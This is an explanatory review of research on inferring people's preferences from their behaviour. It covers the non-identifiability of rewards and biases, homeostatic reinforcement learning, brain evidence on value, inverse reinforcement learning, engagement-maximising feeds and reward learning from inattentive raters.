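*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. It describes a person by a reward function, R, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

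Suppose the person with the alarm clock stays in bed one morning. At least four combinations of rewards and planner explain this choice.

| Reading | Reward for staying in bed | Reward for getting up | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Stays in bed whatever the rewards |
| Present-biased | 6, immediately | 7, later | Multiplies later rewards by 0.75, then takes the higher |

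On the rational reading she wants to stay in bed, but on the anti-rational and present-biased readings she would be better off getting up.

Watching her for longer may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and the rational reading can still give a reward of 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, much like the utility function u(x, A) that fits any choices. Multiplying these rewards by −1 and reversing the planner gives an anti-rational reading that predicts the same behaviour.

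When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given reward function and planner. Reversing both adds only two minus signs, so any reading and its opposite have programs of about the same length. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings are also among the shortest possible, because each is little more than a description of the person's behavior.

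Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reading most people would find reasonable is longer because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how big those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can affect how much people will pay for goods. A reasonable reading would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

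They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might represent a person's wants and biases separately. A similar argument would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since a theory could consist of one law that lists everything that happens. But the problem of the minus signs remains even if the reasonable reading is the shortest, because its opposite is almost as short. The problem also matters more here than in physics. Two theories that predict the same events are equally good for prediction, but two readings of the same behaviour can imply opposite ways of helping someone.

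### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, and observation cannot supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. For instance, assuming people are at least roughly rational rules out the anti-rational reading, but it does not settle whether someone who stays in bed is making a mistake.

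*Learning human preferences* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) considers how many assumptions a learning program would need. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the program learns the difference well enough to interpret everything else people have written about them. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too similar for a program to learn the difference from a few examples. Armstrong argues, for example, that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices closely resembles a matter of taste. A program might then classify the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes elsewhere.

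*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, because many of a person's values can be inferred from their other values. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and then that she does not want the flu. This could greatly reduce the number of choices an observer needs to see. But the inference assumes that Miriam acts sensibly to get what she wants. An observer who assumed that she acts against her own goals could conclude from the same shot that she wants the flu.

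### Predicting new choices

Rational and anti-rational readings of a person's choices predict the same behaviour, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish between them. Testing a model on new choices can still show whether its extra components capture a real pattern or only fit the choices the theorist has already seen.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared theories of decision-making using 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to find the version of each theory that best fit about 9,000 of the pairs, then tested its predictions on the remaining 1,000 or so. Accuracy here means how often a model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

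| Model | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with one utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, which also distorts probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility functions and two ways of treating probabilities | 84.15% |
| Neural network with no restrictions | 84.81% |

The mixture is a multicomponent model. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. It also has one function that leaves probabilities almost unchanged and another that exaggerates small ones. Neural networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each function. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble.

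The mixture's success is good evidence that the value people give a gamble depends on the alternative. But its advantage is modest, because a single utility function predicts more than 81% of majority choices. Some of the advantage might come from combining many people's answers, as May's cycle of marriage partners may have. To check this, Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to fit individual participants. Its average squared error on their new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory, so differences between people probably do not explain the whole advantage.

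This model is more complex than its number of components suggests, because the networks that set the weights are very flexible. Flexible models also need a lot of data. On datasets as small as those in earlier research, human-designed theories tended to predict better than the ones Peterson and colleagues found with their networks. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues had earlier argued, in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), that human choices are too noisy for standard machine-learning methods to learn from small samples, and presented a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments.

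New choices are a harder test if they come from a different experiment. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) predicted the sure amounts that people considered as good as various gambles. Flexible algorithms did slightly better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same group of participants, but economic models were more reliable when the data came from different groups. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models could achieve when fitted to the new data. The middle 90% of these ratios ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method.

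The difference almost disappeared when the groups had seen the same gambles, so the algorithms' main weakness was unfamiliar gambles rather than unfamiliar people. A multicomponent model that predicts well on new pairs from one experiment may likewise fail on a different kind of choice.

### Evidence from outside the choices

What people approve of can provide information that their actions do not, and in a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing the two. People often approve of more patient choices than they make. If their underlying wants are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. But in a multicomponent model, people may instead give different weights to equally real wants when they approve than when they act. An observer who sees the difference still needs an assumption to tell whether it comes from bias or from different weights.

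Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, even though her rewards are exactly opposite.

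If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The observer would still have to check that the variable named "probability of winning" represented that probability. If Alice is human, response times and brain recordings can provide some evidence about how she decides, but her brain has no named variables.

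## Evidence from brains and learning agents

A model with several components can predict a person's choices well without describing anything in her brain. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but may know none. The office worker may order lunch as if a health component and a taste component were bargaining, even if her brain contains nothing like either. Neuroscientists have looked for separate components in the behaviour and brains of animals and people. Other researchers have built artificial agents with and without separate components to compare their behaviour.

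### Reward from bodily needs

Hunger and thirst look like natural components, because an animal often has to neglect one to satisfy the other. But Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how a single objective can cover both. Each need has a setpoint, the ideal level of something the body regulates, such as blood sugar or water. An animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from the ideal state:

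D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ and h₁* are the current level and setpoint of one variable, h₂ and h₂* are those of another, and so on. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive D rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. If both are 2, D is the straight-line distance between the current levels and the setpoints. The reward from eating or drinking something is how much it reduces D.

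The table shows the reward from a meal that supplies 3 units of food, with n and m both set to 2.

| Food shortage | Water shortage | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, less rewarding to a thirstier one, and punishing to one that is already full. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

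An animal that needs 3 units of food and 4 of water would get a reward of 1 from eating 3 units of food but 1.8 from drinking 3 units of water, so it drinks first. Eating the same amount of food would then give a reward of 2.2, so it eats next. Both actions reduce the same distance, although an observer might think that a thirsty self had given way to a hungry one.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state, provided that it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁ is the drive one step later, the discounted rewards over a long life add up to

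D₀ − (1 − δ) × (D₁ + δD₂ + δ²D₃ + …)

where δ is the discount factor. The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards and punishments along the way would cancel out, and a week of starvation would cost nothing if a big enough meal followed.

D depends on the body's state, much like the utility function that allowed hunger to affect people's choice of snacks. So if an animal's preferences change with its needs, that is not evidence for a multicomponent model.

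Animals do not always seek what their bodies need. They like saccharin, which has no calories, and in one experiment thirsty animals worked for water in their mouths but not for water that went straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how much something will reduce the drive, because digestion is too slow. On this account, an animal that seeks saccharin is mistaken about its needs. A multicomponent model could instead include a separate want for sweetness, and the animal's choices alone would not show which description was right.

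### A sudden taste for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether animals must learn from experience that a new need has changed the value of something. They taught 12 rats that when one metal lever came out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into their mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. They also learned to approach and nibble another lever, which signalled sugar water.

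After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that cause sodium depletion and an intense appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, they presented the salt lever again without salt. The first time it reappeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored a third lever that had never signalled anything. When their sodium levels had returned to normal a few days later, the salt lever attracted them much less.

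A simple learner stores one value for the lever and adjusts it after each outcome. All the outcomes had been unpleasant, so the stored value should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt in their new state. Instead, the rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and worked out what salt was worth to them now. In the model that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds log κ (kappa) to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the animal's normal state and rises with the relevant need. For example, if the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20, the lever's value becomes about +1.

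The experiment is strong evidence against a single stored value, but not against a single objective. Salt brings a depleted body closer to its setpoint, so Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes it rewarding. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a drive function of this kind to model both salt appetite and the activity of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning and motivation. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), when rats in their normal state tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. After sodium depletion, the same taste made the neurons more active than sugar had.

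The 2024 *Reward Bases* model stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's current need. When an animal has eaten its fill of one food, the weight for that food falls, so the model correctly predicts a smaller dopamine response to the next cue for it. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, likewise found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced their dopamine response to a food cue, without further training. The brain might really contain separate stores like these, but they could all serve one objective, because the weights follow the needs of a single body.

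### Habit and foresight

Rats do not always adjust to a new need as quickly as they did with salt. Many researchers explain this by distinguishing two systems of control. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes a goal-directed (or model-based) system, which predicts the consequences of each action, and a habitual (or model-free) system, which attaches values to actions directly from experience. If the canteen moves to another floor, the office worker's goal-directed system directs her to the new floor, but her habitual system may still direct her to the old one. The two systems then conflict over the route, even though her only aim is lunch.

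A post called *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which two actions rats used to get food responded differently to a change in hunger. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for access to food, which they reached by opening a flap. When tested later while full, they still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Other rats learned the task while full and were tested while hungry. They pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often.

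No sensible plan for getting food would include pressing the lever but not opening the flap. One explanation is that pressing the lever depended on a value learned during training, while opening the flap depended on the rats' current hunger. The post suggests that closeness to the food matters, because the body's expectations of eating fade quickly when the food is a few steps away. A similar example in the post is the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he went looking for watermelon again, and felt nauseous only when he got near the stalls.

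To predict such behaviour, a model needs at least two valuations and a rule for which one governs each action, but it does not need two sets of wants. The full rats had no use for the food, so their lever pressing looks more like the result of an outdated estimate than of a second objective. The systems also influence each other. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) found that people's goal-directed reasoning could change the values their habitual system learned. Even if both systems are real, they may not be independent enough to count as separate selves.

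### One learner for each need

Separate components might also survive because they help an agent learn. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) tested this by simulating agents that had to keep several bodily variables near their setpoints. Some agents had one learner for all their needs, and others had a separate learner for each need.

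An earlier version of the study, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), describes a simple case. An agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see the squares next to it and its own four internal levels. Each step raised those levels according to the resources on the new square, while all four levels also fell slowly. Every level started at 0.5 and had a setpoint of 5, and the agent had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

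The single learner was a neural network that received a reward whenever the agent's overall drive fell. The other agent had four smaller networks that together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single one. All four received the same information, but each got a reward only when the deviation in its own variable fell. Each network estimated the future reward from every possible move. The agent then added the four estimates for each move and made the move with the highest total. The numbers below illustrate this rule with two learners.

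| Move | Food learner's estimate | Water learner's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| South | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The agent goes east, although neither learner ranks that move first.

Learning agents usually need to make some random moves early on, or they may settle on a poor strategy. The single learner did well only after a suitable period of such exploration. The separate learners matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues think the conflict between learners replaced random exploration. When the water learner's estimates decide a move, the food learner ends up in places it would not have chosen and learns what is there.

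Separate learners also adapted better to a sudden change. Halfway through the agent's life, the researchers fixed one of its internal levels at 20, far above anything it had experienced. The single learner then controlled the other three levels poorly and showed no clear recovery, while the separate learners kept them stable. In the 2023 simulations, agents with separate learners again adapted better to changing environments, and they continued to perform well as the number of needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues attribute these advantages to built-in exploration and more efficient representations of the world.

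These results show how a mind with several components could have an advantage, but the comparison has several weaknesses. One is that the two agents in the 2022 experiment did not have quite the same goal. The researchers set n to 4 and m to 2, so the separate learners' drives did not add up to the single learner's drive. Suppose an agent is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water. The separate learners would earn a total reward of 9 for eliminating the food shortage and 7 for reducing the water shortage to 3. The single learner would earn 2.4 and 5.6, so it would prefer the water. Some of the difference in performance may therefore have come from the rewards rather than the separation.

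Several learners may also help even if they all share one objective. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes methods that train several value functions to help an agent adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. A better test of whether separate needs help would compare four learners that each pursue one need with four that all pursue the combined objective.

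Adding up estimates can also cause an agent to make worse choices. In standard Q-learning, the method behind these networks, each learner estimates future reward as if it alone would choose every later move. Suppose one path leads to a fork, with food worth 10 on one side and water worth 10 on the other, and the agent can reach only one. Both learners value the path at 10, so the total is 20. The agent will choose this path over one that offers food and water worth 6 each, and will end up with 10 instead of 12.

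Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the benefits of separate learners may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves. That is possible, but the simulations do not show that brains evolved this way. The researchers also judged both agents by a single number, the average total deviation from the setpoints, and by that standard separate learners are a good way to pursue one objective.

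### A common scale in the brain

If the brain does combine separate needs, it may first convert them to a common scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that brain-imaging studies had found such a scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, summarises the evidence. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the value of what a person is offered, whether food, money, attractive faces or many other goods. It also helps to predict how people trade one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which argues against a common scale, acknowledges a study in which activity in one region tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

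The format of an offer seems to matter little to how the brain represents its value. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aloud. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could also identify the value of the spoken lotteries.

*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) questions whether brains routinely compute economic values. Researchers most often associate these values with the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. But people and animals also pay more attention to valuable things and respond to them more vigorously, so activity that rises with value may reflect attention or vigor instead. In a 1999 experiment, neurons in this region responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same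 reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like the result of comparing the rewards than like the values used to compare them. Other studies have found responses that depend less on the alternatives.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

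An agent can learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning methods strengthen actions that turn out better than expected, and may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent then always gets the most juice, but these strengths don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

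An experiment from 2015 suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Suppose option A wins a euro 75% of the time and option B 25% of the time, while option C loses a euro 25% of the time and option D 75% of the time. People learn to choose A over B and C over D. When the researchers then offered choices like the one between B and C, people tended to take C, even though it can only lose money. C had been the better option in its pair, and B the worse one. This tendency is hard to explain if people had stored the options' values on one common scale, and it doesn't show that they wanted to lose money.

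Sripada replies that such learning methods still use a common scale. The agent has to add up all the rewards that followed an action, whether food, safety or money, to decide how much to strengthen it. This is a good reply about learning, but it does not mean that an observer could find the values in the brain at the time of choice. Sripada also suggests that a common scale may help settle which system controls an action when systems such as habit and foresight compete. In that case, the scale would be part of a multicomponent model's combination rule.

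Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled whether values in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites evidence from electrical stimulation that they do. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), switching off part of the region made no difference, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of damaging or inactivating the region as conflicting. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still treats value as one of several competing theories of what the region does.

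Even clear proof of a common scale would fit both kinds of model. The office worker could score health and taste on one scale and still weight them differently on her birthday. The single-objective model requires her to trade one for the other at the same rate across menus and over time, unless a change in her needs explains the difference. Neurons whose response to one reward depends on the alternative might help explain why decoys work. Hayden and Niv see decoy effects as a natural result of learning relative preferences, but they accept that decoys could also affect a brain that computes values, if it adjusts those values to the range of options available.

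## Inferring wants from conflicting behaviour

An AI system usually has no brain recordings to learn from, so it must infer what people wanted from what they did. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. The program searches for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

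Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a version of the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a goal. A machine could copy the behaviour directly, but a reward function is often a much shorter description of it. It can also be more useful when circumstances change. If a road closes, a robot that has inferred that the driver wants to arrive quickly can plan a new route, which it couldn't do if it had only copied the driver's turns.

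Many methods use Bayes' rule:

P(wants | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | wants) × P(wants)

The last term is how plausible the wants seemed beforehand. The middle term requires a model of how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer this model. Researchers usually assume the Boltzmann formula, in which people choose well apart from random errors.

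### The donut shop and the vegetarian café

Random errors poorly describe someone who keeps giving in to the same temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead models this person as a planner who divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k controls how impatient she is. This hyperbolic discounting, like present bias, can make her reverse a plan as a reward gets closer.

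In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, a donut gives her 10 units of utility on arrival, and the café gives her 30 units one step after arrival. At the start, the café is six steps away, the donut shop on her route is four steps away, and another branch in a different direction is three steps away. The café is then worth 30/8 = 3.75 to her and the nearer donut shop 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop on her route, a donut is worth 10 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 30/4 = 7.5, so she goes in.

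An observer can learn more from her route than from her destination. If she had wanted only a donut, she would have gone to the nearer branch. With these distances, her walk makes sense if the café is worth between 20 and 40 units to her. Below 20 she would not have set out for it, and above 40 she would have walked past the donuts.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, knows she would give in at the donut shop's door, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. If the detour adds two steps, the café is still worth 30/10 = 3 to her at the start, more than the nearer donut shop.

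Suppose an observer sees the same person make three trips, ending up with donuts twice and taking Beth's detour to the café once. A method that allows only random errors infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as a mistake. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

Some made-up probabilities show how one trip can outweigh two. Suppose a donut lover would make each donut trip with probability 0.8 and take the detour with probability 0.02. For someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.12. The probability of all three trips is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128 for the donut lover and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.0192 for the café lover. If both kinds of people are equally common, the probability that she is a café lover is 0.0192/(0.0128 + 0.0192), or 60%. If the donut lover's probability of taking the detour is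 only 0.01, the figure rises to 75%. Evans and colleagues' figure also rose when they changed their starting assumptions to make large random errors less likely. Their program makes this kind of calculation for many combinations of utilities, impatience, error rates and types of planner.

When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this does not show that most people would think so, but hardly anyone would have chosen the café if people simply counted trips. In another experiment, people who already had evidence that Alice liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of her walk. Without that evidence, people more often suggested that she did not know about the nearer branch or liked the other one better.

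Agreement with human judges gives the method only limited support, because Alice is fictional and nobody can check what she wanted. The model also assumes that the preference that counts is the one she has before discounting.

### Getting the planner wrong

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. For example, a driver who overlooks a patch of ice may seem to like driving on ice if the observer assumes she notices everything. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) avoids this assumption by estimating the limits of a driver's attention.

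In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of misjudging people's attitudes to risk. They simulated users who compared ways for a robot to move through a crowd. Some of these users gave too much weight to rare collisions. A learner that assumed people maximise expected utility could account for their caution only by changing its estimate of what they valued, so it made worse choices for them than a learner that allowed for distorted probabilities. But the expected-utility learner did better for users who did maximise expected utility, so adding biases to a model makes it perform worse when people do not have them.

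*Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns the model of behaviour from data, which requires examples where someone already knows what people wanted.

### Why more time can mean less welfare

Online platforms often treat the time people spend on something as a sign that they like it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

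In this model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her reflective system gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. For each item she views, she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Her impulsive system reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

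On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items, and each leaves her v − W better off. After that, she cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive system, so she sees another p/(1 − p) items and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows three ways of changing a feed when W is 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items seen | Welfare |
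|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Each change doubles the length of her session, but only the first makes her better off. The padded feed is like a series of long instructional videos where one short video would do.

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these feeds apart. If it keeps making the original feed harder to stop using, sessions get longer until p reaches 10/11, when she sees 15 items and gains nothing. If p rises any further, she suddenly stops visiting, because her reflective system decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the feed that maximises her time reduces her welfare to zero.

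Time spent can be a reasonable guide to welfare. Suppose items that are harder to resist are also better, so that v is 3 + p. Her welfare then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. If no items are very hard to resist and all are about equally valuable, maximising time gives her nearly as much welfare as possible.

This is a switching model in which the impulsive component gets the first chance to act. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that only the reflective component's gains count as welfare.

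### Teaching a feed what to recommend

A user might try to improve her feed by refusing items she does not want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Calm music is worth 10 units to her each time, and the singer's songs are worth 8. She and many other people listen to the singer for longer, so a system that maximises listening time starts by recommending the singer.

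If she accepts, she gets 8 units every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the system infers what kind of listener she is and plays calm music from then on. With a discount factor of γ (gamma) per recommendation, refusing is better when

γ × 10/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from what she really wants and r(a) the reward from the tempting alternative. Here the answer is 10/2, or five recommendations. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5 units, she would have to look 20 recommendations ahead. With a shorter horizon she keeps accepting, and her record looks just like that of someone who wants to hear the singer.

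A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance, because she could press it and still listen some of the time. If calm music keeps her listening half as long as the singer does and pressing the button reduces her utility by 0.4 units, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.2. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item is and that the system knows how each kind of user behaves, so real users may need more patience.

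### What people do with limits and feeds

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best field evidence that people use their phones more than they want. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also set themselves daily limits, which they usually could not override immediately. Of those, 78% chose to set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the experiment ended. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep this access for three weeks, whereas almost nobody would pay for commitment in the experiment Toussaert cites.

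Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute direct effect of the limits because their model includes habits, so that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. They found some evidence of habits when they paid people $2.50 for each hour of use cut. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after the payments ended. The 22 minutes is the safer estimate, but it may also be too high for the general public because the surveys led participants through setting limits.

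Self-control problems also affect some people's use much more than others'. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to these problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. The data are from 2020, before short videos became so common.

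Time limits show that people want to spend less time online, but not which items they would rather skip. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The tweets were the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking had selected for the user and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, the user said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

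Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more political hostility (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement thus seems to be a reasonable but weak guide to what people want to see in general, and a misleading one for politics.

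In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked people about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. Replies may partly explain the gap. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to did not. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. However, the evidence on likes and replies comes from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

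### People who are still learning or barely looking

Someone with no conflicting wants can still mislead an observer while she is learning what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a viewer who tries several genres of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. Her reward function is fixed, but she has to discover it. They assume that her average loss from choosing inferior options shrinks towards zero as she learns.

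An observer can then do well by always guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last. These guesses repeat her choices one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than hers. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn how strongly such a person prefers one option to another. A viewer who likes comedies almost as much as thrillers and a viewer who hates comedies may both end up watching only thrillers. An assistant would need to know which viewer it was helping if she had time only for a short comedy.

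If she keeps making Boltzmann errors as her estimates improve, her choices do reveal the strength of her preferences, because the size of the gap affects how often she still picks a comedy. Neither result covers a viewer whose tastes themselves change as she watches.

Raters who compare AI systems' outputs pose a different problem, since they may know what they want but fail to notice which output provides it. If they split evenly between two outputs, a standard reward model treats the outputs as equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one of them may instead have a serious flaw that is hard to see. In Xing's model,

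ln(odds of choosing x over y) = default + attention × (quality of x − quality of y)

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer, and attention varies from one comparison to the next.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better output in every pair, yet a standard reward model ranks B above A. The log-odds for the three comparisons are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. The direct comparison puts A 0.4 above B, but A is only 0.4 above C while B is 2 above it, which suggests that A is 1.6 below B. The scores that best fit all three comparisons put B slightly ahead, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not change that.

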